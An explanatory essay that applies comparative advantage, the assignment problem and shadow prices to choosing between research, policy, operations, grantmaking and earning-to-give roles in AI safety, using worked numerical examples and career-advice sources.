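# Comparative and absolute advantage in allocating people across AI safety work

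## What do absolute and comparative advantage mean for people who share a goal?

Comparative advantage is an idea from trade economics that explains why two countries can both gain from trading even when one of them makes everything with less labour than the other. People who work on AI safety, the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm, have applied the idea to dividing a small number of jobs among people who could do several of them well.

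A computer science graduate who writes clearly, has worked in a parliamentary office and likes organising things could plausibly do research, policy work or operations (the work that keeps an organisation running). AI safety employers have few posts of each kind, and when she takes one, she leaves the others to somebody else. Which post she should take depends both on what she is best at and on who would fill the others.

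### The work and the people who do it

Technical researchers study how AI systems behave and develop ways to test and control them. Engineers build the software this requires. At the leading AI companies the two jobs are separate, according to MATS Research, an organisation that trains new safety researchers and held 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Researchers there try out ideas, and engineers then work them into a product, where a change that reduces harmful answers must not make the model worse at writing code or following instructions. Policy specialists spend much of their time explaining technical matters to non-experts in meetings, memos and reports, and need to know how a government makes decisions in practice. Operations staff handle finance, hiring, legal matters and events. Field-builders bring people and money into AI safety, for instance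 by running fellowships, and grantmakers decide which projects get philanthropic funding.

It is uncertain how many people do all this. The newest overall estimate is "a few thousand people", from *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (February 2026) by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. A 2025 count found about 1,100, with roughly 600 at technical organisations and 500 at organisations for policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. 80,000 Hours thought this too low because it included only organisations that openly describe their work as AI safety. That is a good reason for a higher estimate, though their figure is a judgement rather than a count. The number at the AI companies themselves may be quite small. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) guessed that the people focused on safety there might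 fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred.

A breakdown by job is harder to find. The 2025 count classified people by employer, so a bookkeeper at a research institute counted as technical. The nearest substitute is *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, which tallies the AI safety and security vacancies on 80,000 Hours' job board from March 2023 to March 2026. Of these, 43% called for research skills, 24% for policy, 21% for software engineering, 19% for information security and 7% for outreach. Operations accounted for between 15% and 19%, a range that reflects the job board's use of the same label for strategy until mid-2024. The shares overlap because many posts carried two or three labels, and vacancies differ from headcounts because jobs that people leave often are advertised more. Field-building and grantmaking had no labels of their own,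 but Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at the foundation Coefficient Giving, has roughly estimated that there were 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers worldwide as of about spring 2026.

### Ricardo's cloth and wine

In *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), the English economist David Ricardo imagined England and Portugal each making a fixed quantity of cloth and a fixed quantity of wine. England needs 100 workers for a year to make the cloth and 120 to make the wine. Portugal needs 90 for the cloth and 80 for the wine. Portugal therefore has an absolute advantage in both, meaning that it is better than England at each kind of work, but it can still gain by buying English cloth.

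The reason is opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative that one gives up by doing something. Here, the opportunity cost of each product is the amount of the other that the same workers could have made. The 100 English workers who make one lot of cloth could have made 100/120 of one lot of wine, or about 0.83. The 90 Portuguese workers who make the same amount of cloth could have made 90/80 of one lot of wine, or about 1.13.

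| Country | Workers per lot of cloth | Workers per lot of wine | Wine given up per lot of cloth | Cloth given up per lot of wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | 100 | 120 | 0.83 | 1.20 |
| Portugal | 90 | 80 | 1.13 | 0.89 |

England gives up less wine than Portugal to make a lot of cloth, and Portugal gives up less cloth than England to make a lot of wine. This comparison is Ricardo's ratio test, and it implies that England should make the cloth and Portugal the wine. If each country makes one lot of each product, England uses 220 workers and Portugal 170. If England instead makes both lots of cloth and Portugal both lots of wine, and they swap one for one, each country ends up with the same goods, but England uses 200 workers and Portugal 160. This frees 20 people in England and 10 in Portugal for other work.

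A little further on, Ricardo conceded that English capitalists, and consumers in both countries, would do better still if the English capital and labour used to make cloth moved to Portugal and made it there. He thought capital stayed in England because people dislike leaving home and trusting their property to foreign laws. Within a single country capital moves freely, and there, he wrote, nobody would exchange the produce of 100 workers for that of 80. His example can still apply to colleagues in one field, because ability is even less mobile between people than capital was between countries. One person cannot work her hours with another person's talent.

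### From countries to colleagues

In the trade example, Portugal makes wine because it gets more cloth that way, and the trade would stop if either country ended up worse off. People who share a goal don't need a separate gain in return for specializing. If one of them moves to a job she is less good at and the group achieves more as a result, the move serves her own goal too.

80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* describes a choice that Benjamin Todd and a man called Matt faced in the organisation's early days. Each was deciding whether to run it or to "earn to give", which means taking a well-paid job and donating much of the salary. They judged that Todd would be the better chief executive and Matt the better earner, so Todd ran the organisation and Matt earned to give. Todd notes that this was the right division even though, considering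 only his own options, he might have done more good by earning. Neither had to compensate the other. But they also wanted jobs that they would enjoy and that would help their later careers, so the shared aim did not settle everything, and it will settle less among people who know each other less well.

A country can also divide its labour finely. England might put 150 workers on cloth and 70 on wine, then move them across one at a time. But a person usually fills one post, and a community that needs a head of operations gets little from a tenth of each of ten people's time. When each person fills a single post, one has to compare the total that each complete arrangement would achieve, because ratios don't show how large the amounts at stake are. In a community with a shared goal, a person's comparative advantage is therefore the role they should fill in the best joint allocation of everyone.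 Ricardo's ratio test is a different calculation, though it often picks out the same role.

Traders also have prices, which let them act on comparative advantage without calculating it. The merchant in Ricardo's chapter doesn't know how many workers it takes to make wine. He sees that cloth costs £45 in England and sells for £50 in Portugal, so he ships it. Safety research and policy advice have no such prices, and 80,000 Hours accepts that people trying to do good have to coordinate in some other way.

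### Four ways of comparing jobs

Without prices, people resort to comparing themselves with others, and the result depends on whom they choose for the comparison. 80,000 Hours distinguishes several comparisons that are easy to confuse. Single-player advantage is the job in which a person would do the most good if nobody else changed what they did. Personal fit is how productive the person would be in a job compared with others likely to take it. Relative fit is how good the person would be in a role compared with other members of the same community.

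Absolute and comparative advantage can differ widely, as this invented example shows. Ana, Ben and Chloe belong to a small community with one post each in research, policy and operations. Nobody from outside is applying this year. The numbers represent how much good each person would do in each post, and the last row is for a typical hire.

| Person | Research | Policy | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
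| Ana | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| Ben | 16 | 6 | 8 |
| Chloe | 7 | 9 | 4 |
| Typical applicant | 10 | 4 | 5 |

Ana's single-player advantage is in research, where she would do 10 units of good. Her personal fit is best in policy, where she would be twice as productive as the typical applicant. She would be 1.4 times as productive as the typical applicant in operations and no better than typical in research. Her relative fit is best in operations, where she would do 7 units of good and Ben and Chloe would average 6. Her lead over their average is smaller in policy, and in research she falls below it.

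Finding Ana's comparative advantage requires everyone's rows of the table, not just her own, because we have to compare all six ways of assigning the three people to the three posts. The best arrangement puts Ben in research, Chloe in policy and Ana in operations, for a total of 32. If Ana moves to policy and Chloe covers operations, the total is 28. If Ana does research, the total is at most 27, so she should take the operations post.

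By 80,000 Hours' rough rule, single-player advantage is the value of the role multiplied by personal fit. In the table, policy is worth 4 with a typical person in the post, and Ana is twice as good, so her value there is 8. Replacing personal fit with relative fit gives a first guess at comparative advantage, but only a guess, because relative fit reduces the rest of the community to an average and so leaves out what Ben or Chloe would do instead. Ana can find her single-player advantage if she can judge her own prospects, which is hard enough, but to find her comparative advantage she needs everyone's row of the table. 80,000 Hours therefore suggests starting from single-player advantage and adjusting it as evidence about other people comes in. In many cases, the two will be the same job.

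### The common misreading

When someone says "my comparative advantage is research", they usually mean either that research is what they are best at or that they do it better than other people, which is absolute advantage. Ana should do operations even though it is the weakest of her three options and Ben would be better at it, because Ben is worth far more in research and Chloe would be poor at operations.

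Who should do which job depends on what the cause needs as well as on what each person can do. *Comparative advantage in the talent market*, a 2018 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site for people trying to do the most good they can with limited time and money), describes two campaigners against factory farming. One has a biology degree and long experience as an activist, and the other has a history degree and a little experience as an activist. The biologist should research meat substitutes and leave the campaigning to the historian, because only the biologist can do the science. But if the world had plenty of able meat-substitute researchers and too few activists, the biologist should campaign too, even though her abilities would be the same.

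The same essay warns that most of us compare ourselves with our friends, who tend to resemble us. Someone whose friends all start new projects, and do it better than she does, may conclude that she should leave that to them, even if hardly anyone in the wider community is willing to start one. She should instead compare herself with everyone who could share the work. That includes outsiders who would do the job just as well, such as development economists at the United Nations, the essay's example.

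That group also changes over time. A commenter on the essay imagined two people, C and D. C is 50% better than D at operations and 75% better at research, so Ricardo's ratio test would put C in research. But operations is short of people, so C goes there and D does the research. A few years later E joins, who is better at operations than C, and by then C can't easily switch to research. The commenter advised thinking about comparative advantage over a whole working life. That seems right but incomplete. Another reader pointed out that C was doing operations work the community needed until E arrived, and whether that was worth the lost research depends on how long E took to arrive.

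## When does comparative advantage change who should take which job?

Nobody needs to think about comparative advantage when a community has room for everyone who wants to do a given kind of work. 80,000 Hours illustrates this with two invented people, Carlie and Dave, who each choose between research and outreach. The numbers are units of good done.

| Person | Research | Outreach |
|---|---|---|
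| Carlie | 2 | 7 |
| Dave | 1 | 4 |

With unlimited posts, both should do outreach, for a total of 11. Each takes the job in which they would do more good, without needing to know anything about the other.

Suppose the community can use only one researcher and one outreach worker, so a second person in either job would add nothing. With Carlie in outreach and Dave in research, the total is 7 + 1 = 8. If they swap jobs, it is 2 + 4 = 6. So Dave should do research, even though outreach is his single-player advantage and Carlie would be the better researcher. Dave's personal fit is also better in outreach, where he would be 57% as productive as Carlie, compared with 50% in research.

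A hard limit on posts is an extreme case of diminishing returns, where each extra worker adds less than the one before. Milder cases are common. A research group that can afford three people will probably hire an economist, a biologist and a psychologist before it hires a second economist, and a fourth person will add less than any of them.

### Differences and ratios

Ricardo's ratio test gives the wrong answer for Carlie and Dave. Carlie gives up 7/2 = 3.5 units of outreach for each unit of research, and Dave gives up 4. The test would therefore assign Carlie to research, and the total would be 6 instead of 8. 80,000 Hours explains the correct answer by calling Dave "relatively less bad at research compared to outreach than Carlie". That is false as a claim about ratios, because his research is worth 25% of his outreach and hers is worth 29%. But 80,000 Hours also gives the right reason,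 which is that Carlie would lose 5 units by leaving outreach and Dave would lose only 3.

The economist James Heckman makes the point in general form in his lecture notes. With two people and two posts, write *a*₁₂ for what person 1 would produce in post 2, and so on. As Heckman (2023), in *Notes on “Assignment Problems and the Location of Economic Activities”*, sets out, person 1 belongs in post 1 and person 2 in post 2 when

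*a*₁₁ − *a*₁₂ > *a*₂₁ − *a*₂₂.

Ricardo's ratio test uses division instead of subtraction: *a*₁₁/*a*₁₂ > *a*₂₁/*a*₂₂. In one of Heckman's examples, the first worker would produce 5 at the first firm and 1 at the second, the second worker would produce 6 and 4, and both tests give the same answer. In his other example, the first worker would produce 1 and 9, and the second 2 and 11. The first worker is nine times as productive at the second firm as at the first, and the second worker only five and a half times, so the ratio test sends the first worker to the second firm. Total output is then 9 + 2 = 11, but the opposite assignment would produce 1 + 11 = 12.

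The best assignment here depends on differences because a swap moves whole people. When Carlie and Dave change places, the total rises by what one of them gains and falls by what the other loses. The size of either amount as a percentage of what that person does elsewhere doesn't matter.

Ratios matter when the community needs a certain quantity of research and doesn't mind how many people produce it. Suppose it needs one unit a year, and people can divide their time. If Dave spends the whole year producing that unit, Carlie can do 7 units of outreach. If Carlie produces it in half a year instead, Carlie can do 3.5 units of outreach in the other half and Dave can do 4, for a total of 7.5. The ratio test therefore gives the right answer in this case. *Beyond Ricardo* (Costinot and Vogel, 2015) surveys trade models of this kind, in which output is proportional to labour and relative productivity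 determines who makes what.

Being able to divide time is not enough, though. If research and outreach are still one full-time post each, and Carlie and Dave spend half the year in each, they achieve 7, halfway between 8 and 6. Heckman's notes show that splitting people between posts never beats the best arrangement in which each person holds one post. The right test therefore depends on what is limited. An institute that needs one head of operations should look at differences, because it has a single post to fill. If colleagues have forty briefing papers to write and any of them can write any number, ratios are a better guide.

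### When two kinds of work combine

So far the total value has been the value of research plus the value of outreach, but the two often combine in other ways. 80,000 Hours gives the example of events and marketing, where nobody comes to an event they haven't heard of, and marketing is useless without an event. Economists describe this with a production function, a formula that turns the amounts of each kind of work into a total value. Let *R* be all the research that Carlie and Dave produce and *O* all the outreach, and let the numbers in their table now stand for output instead of good done.

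80,000 Hours tries several such formulas in an appendix, but there Dave's outreach is 3 instead of 4. With a 3, Dave gives up 3 units of outreach for each unit of research, while Carlie gives up 3.5. Dave is then the choice for research under both the ratio test and the difference test, so the two no longer conflict. The table below uses the original 4.

| Total value | Carlie outreach, Dave research | Carlie research, Dave outreach | Both outreach | Both research |
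|---|---|---|---|---|
| *R* + *O* | 8 | 6 | 11 | 3 |
| √*R* + √*O* | 3.65 | 3.41 | 3.32 | 1.73 |
| *R* × *O* | 7 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| √*R* × √*O* | 2.65 | 2.83 | 0 | 0 |
| *R*² + *O*² | 50 | 20 | 121 | 9 |

The square roots in the second row represent diminishing returns, since doubling both kinds of work multiplies the total by only 1.4. Dave still belongs in research, even with no fixed limit on the number of posts.

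When the two outputs multiply, the answer reverses and Carlie should do the research, since that gives 2 × 4 = 8 and the other assignment gives 1 × 7 = 7. This agrees with the ratio test, because dividing both products by 4 × 7 gives 2/7 and 1/4. With the appendix's figure of 3 for Dave's outreach, Dave should do the research, by 7 to 6. Taking square roots before multiplying changes the totals but not their order. If Carlie and Dave could also divide their time, the best plan would be for Carlie to spend about four-fifths of hers on research and the rest on outreach, for a product of about 8.6.

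The last row has increasing returns, where doubling an input more than doubles its value. Both people should then do outreach, and comparative advantage doesn't affect the choice. Increasing returns can also make someone more valuable outside the work they produce most of. Suppose one person can produce 10 units of outreach and no research, and a second can produce 3 units of research or 2 of outreach. If the second person does research, the total value is 3² + 10² = 109. If the second person does outreach instead, it is (2 + 10)² = 144.

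The values of research and policy work in AI safety probably combine in a way that is somewhere between adding and multiplying. A good research paper has some value even if no policy specialist ever explains it to a government, so strict multiplication, which would make either kind of work worthless alone, seems too strong. Whether particular colleagues raise the value of each other's work is a separate question from how to fill posts. From here on, we assume that each post adds its own amount to the total.

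### The assignment problem

Checking every arrangement is easy with three people and three posts, but ten people can fill ten posts in 3,628,800 ways. Economists use the term "assignment problem" for the task of putting one person in each post so that the total is as high as possible, given what each person would achieve in each post. Linear programming, a standard way of maximising a total subject to limits, solves even large cases. *A Survey on Assignment Markets*, by Núñez and Rafels, describes one of the problem's first uses in economics, a 1957 paper by Koopmans and Beckmann on matching factories to sites. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* recommends an informal version called the portfolio approach, which means thinking about the best allocation of job seekers across open roles and then trying to move the actual allocation towards it.

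The entries in such a table have to measure good done, not skill. In *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at*, West (2022) describes talking to people who were considering joining the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity. Some reasoned that they were the best in the world at tuning their company's obscure database, a skill no charity needed, so their comparative advantage was to stay where they were. West replied that the world may need a slightly below-average graphic designer at a charity more than it needs the best database specialist at a company. In the table, the database job would get a low number however good the specialist was.

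Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe once more have one post each in research, policy and operations to fill, but with different abilities from before.

| Person | Research | Policy | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Ben | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Chloe | 6 | 3 | 4 |

Ana has an absolute advantage in all three jobs, and each of the three people would do the most good in research. If the research team chose first, it would take Ana. The best remaining option would then be Ben in policy and Chloe in operations, for a total of 10 + 4 + 4 = 18. The best arrangement puts Ben in research, Ana in policy and Chloe in operations, for a total of 8 + 9 + 4 = 21. None of the other five arrangements totals more than 18. Moving from research to policy loses only 1 unit for Ana, but 4 for Ben.

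In practice, these numbers would be guesses. If the rest of the table is right, Ana should work in policy as long as she would do more than 6 units of good there, so the true figure could be almost a third below the estimate of 9 without changing where she should work.

### Slot prices

Ana, Ben and Chloe could also find the best of the six arrangements without comparing them all, if each post carried a suitable deduction from the good a person does there. Suppose the deduction is 3 units for research, 1 for policy and none for operations.

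| Person | Research, less 3 | Policy, less 1 | Operations, less 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7 | **8** | 6 |
| Ben | **5** | 3 | 3 |
| Chloe | 3 | 2 | **4** |

Each person now picks the highest number in their own row, and all three end up in the right post. This must give the highest total. Every arrangement fills the same three posts, so the prices always add up to 4, and subtracting them doesn't change which arrangement is best. After the subtraction, no arrangement can beat one in which everybody has their own highest number. Here those numbers add up to 8 + 5 + 4 = 17, and adding back the 4 gives 21.

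The game theorists Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik studied prices like these in 1972. *The Assignment Game I* uses houses instead of posts, and buyers who each want one house instead of people seeking work. Each buyer picks the house whose value to them exceeds its price by the most. With suitable prices, no two buyers pick the same house, and the total value is as high as it can be. Such prices always exist, and usually more than one set works, although buyers who are tied between houses sometimes have to be assigned one of them.

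A slot price, which economists call a shadow price, is how much one more post of a given kind would add to the community's total. If a second research post opened, moving Chloe into it from operations would raise the total from 21 to 23. A second post in policy or operations would add nothing, so the slot prices are 2 for research, 0 for policy and 0 for operations. At those prices Ana and Ben still choose correctly, but Chloe is indifferent between research (6 − 2) and operations (4 − 0). Prices of 3, 1 and 0 break that tie. The highest prices that still support the best arrangement are 8, 7 and 4, each equal to what the community would lose if that post closed. Núñez and Rafels give the general result for the lowest and highest supporting prices.

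The lowest prices also show what each person adds. Without Ben, Ana and Chloe could do at most 15 units of good, with Ana in policy and Chloe in research. Ben's marginal value is therefore 21 − 15 = 6 units, although he does 8 in his post. The 2-unit difference is the price of the research post, which Chloe could fill if Ben left it open.

Prices also explain why we compare differences in output when assigning people to posts, but ratios when choosing quantities to produce. The price of a post is a flat charge, the same for anyone who takes it. If the outreach post costs 4 and the research post is free, Carlie gets 3 from outreach and 2 from research, so she stays in outreach. Dave gets nothing from outreach and 1 from research, so he moves to research. A price per unit of output is instead multiplied by the amount each person produces. If a unit of research sells for 3.75 and a unit of outreach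 for 1, Carlie can earn 7.5 in research and 7 in outreach, while Dave can earn 3.75 in research and 4 in outreach, so Carlie does the research and Dave does the outreach.

Given the right prices, Ana needs to know only her own row of the table, but without a market, finding those prices takes everyone's.

### Earning to give

80,000 Hours also applies comparative advantage to the choice between earning to give and working directly on the problem. Its example now has 30 people like Carlie and 30 like Dave, and each direct worker costs $2.

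| Type of person | Value in direct work | Donation if earning |
|---|---|---|
| Carlie | 3 | $4 |
| Dave | 1 | $2 |

If all 30 Daves earn, they donate $60, which pays for all 30 Carlies to do direct work and produces 90 units of value. If 20 Carlies earn instead, they donate $80, which pays for the other 10 Carlies and all the Daves to do direct work. This arrangement raises more money and funds more direct workers, but produces only 60 units of value. So the Daves should earn, even though each of them can donate only half as much as a Carlie.

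80,000 Hours compares only these two plans, but the first is the best possible plan. If everyone earned, the group would have $180. Each Carlie who moves to direct work costs the group $6 ($2 in salary and $4 in lost donations) and produces 3 units of value, or 0.5 per dollar. Each Dave who moves costs it $4 and produces 1 unit, or 0.25 per dollar. The group therefore does best by spending all $180 on Carlies, which pays for exactly 30 of them.

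The comparison here has to be a ratio because dollars can't be subtracted from units of value, and because money from many donors goes into one pool, where a dollar counts the same whoever gave it. Ricardo's ratio test, which leaves out the salaries, gives the same answer, since a Carlie gives up 0.75 units of value for each dollar she donates and a Dave gives up 0.5.

Even so, people like Carlie shouldn't always do direct work. If each direct worker cost $4, the 30 Daves could pay for only 15 of them. The best plan would then have 22 Carlies in direct work and the other 8 earning alongside the Daves, so people with identical abilities should take different jobs.

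In a 2018 article, 80,000 Hours argued that high earning potential is not in itself a reason to earn to give, because others in the community may be able to earn even more. It reported that some people already in direct work could have donated over $500,000 a year.

### When comparative advantage can be ignored

In all these examples, comparative advantage matters because too many people would do the most good in the same job. If no kind of post is scarce, every slot price is zero and each person should take the job with the highest number in their own row. The same holds if the community's skills match its needs. Suppose half its posts are in research and half in operations, and half its members are best suited to each. Then everyone can take the job that suits them best. But if 70% of them are best suited to research, a fifth of the community has to do operations instead, and it should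 be the people whose impact would fall least.

Sometimes a person has to move, but it doesn't matter who. If Carlie and Dave were both worth 2 in research and 7 in outreach, with one post of each, the total would be 9 whoever did the research. If Dave is going to do outreach whatever happens, Carlie should take the research post, where she can still add 2.

West has found that the theory of comparative advantage misleads people more often than it helps them. Two friends who are the only candidates for the same two jobs should compare themselves, but West thinks this is rare. Candidates usually don't know who else is applying, so West advises them to apply anyway and let the employer choose. That is sensible for people who would otherwise rule themselves out, but an employer mostly sees one column of the table, the one for its own job. When the research team hires Ana, it picks the best applicant,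 and the community ends up with 18 instead of 21. According to 80,000 Hours, hiring managers already allow for this to some degree, because they don't want to take somebody who could do far more good elsewhere. They still have to learn what the candidate's other options are.

80,000 Hours tentatively suggests that comparative advantage also matters less in large populations, because adding one person hardly changes the value of adding the next. A larger version of Carlie and Dave's case supports this. Take 100 people like each of them, and let the total value be √*R* + √*O*. The best plan puts 35 Carlies in research and everyone else in outreach, for a total of 37.6. If the researchers have to be Daves, the best plan uses 55 of them and the total is 37.1, about 1.4% lower. With only one Carlie and one Dave, choosing the wrong researcher lowers the total by more than 6%. The right choice also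 changes, from Dave in the pair to Carlies in the larger group, because 200 people can adjust the quantity of research almost as finely as Ricardo's countries could adjust their cloth production.

Once a group of that size is close to its best plan, its members no longer need to know each other's abilities. One more Dave would add more in outreach than in research, and one more Carlie would add about the same in either, so each person can choose the job where they would do the most good at the margin. Single-player advantage and comparative advantage then coincide. But this works only because the value of another researcher falls gradually. If there are 100 research posts and 100 outreach posts, and adding more would gain nothing, the community still loses 2 units for each Carlie who takes a research post in place of a Dave, as it did when there was one of each.

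Many jobs in AI safety belong to much smaller groups. The field has a few dozen grantmakers, and an institute usually has one head of operations. Group size is little reason to ignore comparative advantage when filling these jobs.

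## Why might a strong researcher do more good in policy or operations?

In the earlier example, Ana belonged in policy even though she was the best researcher of the three, because she would do only 1 unit less good there than in research. People who write about AI safety careers give four reasons why a strong researcher might be in her position. The next-best candidate for a post outside research may be much weaker than the next-best candidate for a research post. A head of operations may let an organisation hire several more researchers. A research manager can raise the output of many juniors. And governments have few people who understand the technology.

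### The next-best candidate

Research attracts a lot of able people. Zurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026, and finds that many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Suppose a strong researcher would do 10 units of good in a research post, where the next-best candidate would do 9. In a policy or operations post she would do 6, and the next-best candidate would do 2. The two posts together would produce 12 units of good if she took the research post and 15 if she took the other.

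The gap looks widest in grantmaking. Mendel (2025), in *three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, recalls that when Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, offered him a job, it told him it had no other candidate if he declined. Muehlhauser (2026), a managing director there, writes in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that when a strong candidate turns down an offer, the result is often one fewer grantmaker. He expects a new recruit to direct more than $30 million in the first year.

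In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimated that there were 30 to 60 grantmakers, though he spent only 20 minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it. His count rises to 70 to 90 if it includes programme leaders, advisers and people in adjacent jobs. He expected AI safety grants to exceed $1 billion in 2026, which would be at least $17 million for each of 60 grantmakers.

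The amount of money a grantmaker directs is a poor measure of the good they add. Muehlhauser says the money a missing grantmaker would have handled usually sits in an account for another year. A new grantmaker therefore mostly gets it spent sooner, though some projects can't wait. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* (August 2026) gives the example of two researchers who were leaving a major AI company and both had other job offers. Coefficient gave them seed money for a new organisation, and a Coefficient grantmaker thinks a slower decision would probably have lost that organisation. 80,000 Hours discloses that its main funder is Coefficient.

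Some readers of Muehlhauser's post doubted that there was a shortage of grantmakers. One named five organisations that he thought could use another $10 million well, and pointed out that temporary grantmakers at a different funder give away millions after a month or two of work. Muehlhauser replied that an organisation may have a funding gap because it wants a wider range of donors, or because the extra spending would fall below Coefficient's bar. He also expected new staff to spend much of their time finding founders for projects that don't exist yet, which takes far longer than answering applications. That is a reasonable answer, but it means that founders are scarce too. Favaloro, who made technical grants at Coefficient when it was called Open Philanthropy, agreed that slow hiring had held back its giving, and added that he and his colleagues had found surprisingly few excellent projects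 ready for money.

Even if grantmakers are scarce, strong researchers may not be the right people to fill the gap. Muehlhauser says that generalist grantmaking often suits people straight out of university. A governance grantmaker told Zurek that moving a senior safety person into the job usually means losing a great deal of valuable work elsewhere, perhaps more than the move is worth. The argument for moving is stronger in technical grantmaking, because Coefficient wants people who could succeed in research, and most of those people don't want to leave research. Hazell thinks people with technical skills underrate grantmaking, but he still wants most of the field to stay in direct work.

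### Operations posts that unlock others

80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* (August 2026) cites two recent surveys in which senior management and operations posts, such as chief operating officer and chief of staff, were the hardest to fill. An organisation without a good person in such a post may be unable to grow. 80,000 Hours knows of one nonprofit that plans to grow from about 40 staff to about 80 within a year, and somebody has to organise the hiring, pay and management of the new staff.

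Much operations work needs no knowledge of AI safety. Organisations can usually find accountants and lawyers outside the field, and chief operating officers almost always hand payroll and taxes to other staff or consultants. A strong researcher has no special advantage in these tasks. Knowledge of the field is more useful in recruitment and programme management, which involve judging researchers and choosing between projects. Someone drawing up a budget may also have to allow for AI changing the organisation's work within a few years. Operations staff in larger organisations need less knowledge of AI safety because their jobs are narrower.

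Zurek finds that employers usually have to choose between juniors who share the organisation's mission and experienced managers who don't. One expert told 80,000 Hours that they would accept several fewer years of management experience in a candidate who could stand in for the organisation's leaders on questions of strategy. A researcher has an advantage over an outsider because she already has much of the necessary knowledge, but she may never have managed anyone.

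People disagree about how scarce good applicants are. Zurek has heard that many openings for generalists attract hundreds of applications, almost none of which meet the employer's expectations. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, said on the podcast *Into AI Safety* that MATS had hired 2% to 3% of its operations applicants and didn't seem to lack qualified ones. MATS is well known, so smaller organisations may find it harder to attract them.

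Suppose a strong researcher is deciding whether to spend a year as an organisation's head of operations. Her own research that year would be worth 3 units, where one unit is what a newly hired researcher achieves in a year. The organisation has money for five more researchers but can't hire them until somebody fills the operations post. Each of the five would otherwise do work worth 0.2 units elsewhere, so hiring them adds 0.8 units each, or 4 in total. Assume that she would be good at the job from the first day and that nobody would replace her in research. If the post would otherwise stay empty all year, her move would add 4 units and lose 3.

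More generally, she should move when

*s* × *n* × (1 − *e*) > *r*,

where *s* is the share of the year for which the post would otherwise be empty, *n* is the number of hires it makes possible, *e* is what each of them would achieve elsewhere, and *r* is the value of her own research. With these numbers, she should stay in research if the organisation would fill the post within nine months without her. She should also stay if the post makes fewer than four hires possible.

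Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Change to the example | Units gained by moving | Units of research lost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 3 | Move |
| Someone equally good would fill the post after six months | 2.0 | 3 | Stay |
| A runner-up would take the post at once and manage three hires | 1.6 | 3 | Stay |
| Two of the five hires would need her as their research supervisor | 2.4 | 3 | Stay |
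| Someone worth 1 unit would replace her in research | 4.0 | 2 | Move |

The assumption that she is good at the job from the first day matters even more. If she spent the first year learning and the organisation hired nobody, she would lose 3 units. She would need three more years, at a gain of 1 unit a year, to make that up. So the move would do more good only if the post would otherwise have stayed empty for more than four years, and few organisations would wait that long. The unlocking argument is therefore much stronger for researchers who have already run something.

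Operations staff can also free up their colleagues' time. In a 2018 podcast episode, 80,000 Hours described Tanya Singh, an executive assistant at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, as freeing more than an hour of other people's time for each hour she worked. That rate would justify the researcher's move to operations only if the researcher's colleagues were about as productive as she is. If they each achieved 1 unit a year to her 3, she would have to free three hours of their time for every hour she worked. Tara Mac Aulay, an operations manager, objected to counting only hours, because good operations staff can also let an organisation do things it couldn't do before.

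### Managing other researchers

MATS Research found that technical organisations lack senior people to supervise juniors, and that each senior researcher can mentor only a few before the quality drops. The shortage makes employers very selective, since they can take on only people who need little supervision. Kidd told Haimes that the main hiring need at safety organisations with 10 to 30 staff is for what he calls "amplifiers", people with some technical background who help researchers get more done.

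A research manager plans projects, sets goals, reviews papers and handles logistics. If the researcher in the calculation managed ten juniors who would each achieve 1 unit under the next-best manager, she would have to raise their output by 30% to match the 3 units of her own research.

A strong researcher may do more good by managing junior researchers, but Zurek points out that a great research manager need not be a great researcher. 80,000 Hours also says that research managers don't need to know the work as deeply as the researchers do. This weakens the case for moving the strongest researchers into management, because an average researcher who is good with people might manage the juniors just as well, and the community would lose less research. Kidd says that most of MATS's research managers have academic experience and that some came from start-ups or consulting.

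Juniors also need to learn which research questions are worth pursuing, a skill that MATS Research describes as perhaps the most essential and the hardest to cultivate. A strong researcher may be the only person who can teach it, but she can mentor a few juniors while continuing her own work.

### Technical knowledge in government

When governments set up AI safety institutes, they had to find hundreds of people with technical governance experience who would choose public service over better-paid corporate jobs. Many came from nonprofits, according to 80,000 Hours. John Teichman, who carried out the MATS interviews, described demand for people who understand both AI safety and how an institution works, and can turn broad ideas into government action. Zurek, citing unpublished data, also reports a need for experienced political operators.

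The evidence is thinner for policy than for operations or grantmaking. MATS held fewer interviews about governance than about technical work, and Zurek is less certain about policy than about any other kind of job. The most comprehensive public account of policy hiring that Zurek found dates from 2023.

A technical researcher has only part of what these posts require. Interviewees told MATS Research that many technically strong candidates don't know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch or how officials actually make policy. People pick up much of this knowledge by working in government and can't get it from reading alone. People in these posts also have to work with political opponents and accept partial wins.

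Some government posts require a particular citizenship, a security clearance, or a degree in law or policy, which even a strong researcher may lack. Work on US policy usually means spending a lot of time in Washington, and work on EU policy probably means living in Brussels. Zurek counts roughly 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for policy work and guesses that several hundred fellows finish them each year. At least a few of these programmes accepted fewer people than they had room for, possibly because too few applicants met the basic requirements.

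Officials also have to be willing to use what a researcher knows. When asked what people overrate in AI safety, Kidd suggested security and governance, and said that governance work matters only if the administration cares enough to adopt the policies. That seems too strong, because an official can prepare a policy before her superiors want it. But Kidd's point is a good reason for a researcher to find out what an office can decide before joining it.

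### Reasons to stay in research

80,000 Hours' older career review *Operations management in high-impact organisations* describes people who were good at research by ordinary standards but chose operations because they were better at it relative to others in the community. One of them, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had a PhD but began as a project manager at the Future of Humanity Institute, and later directed the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge.

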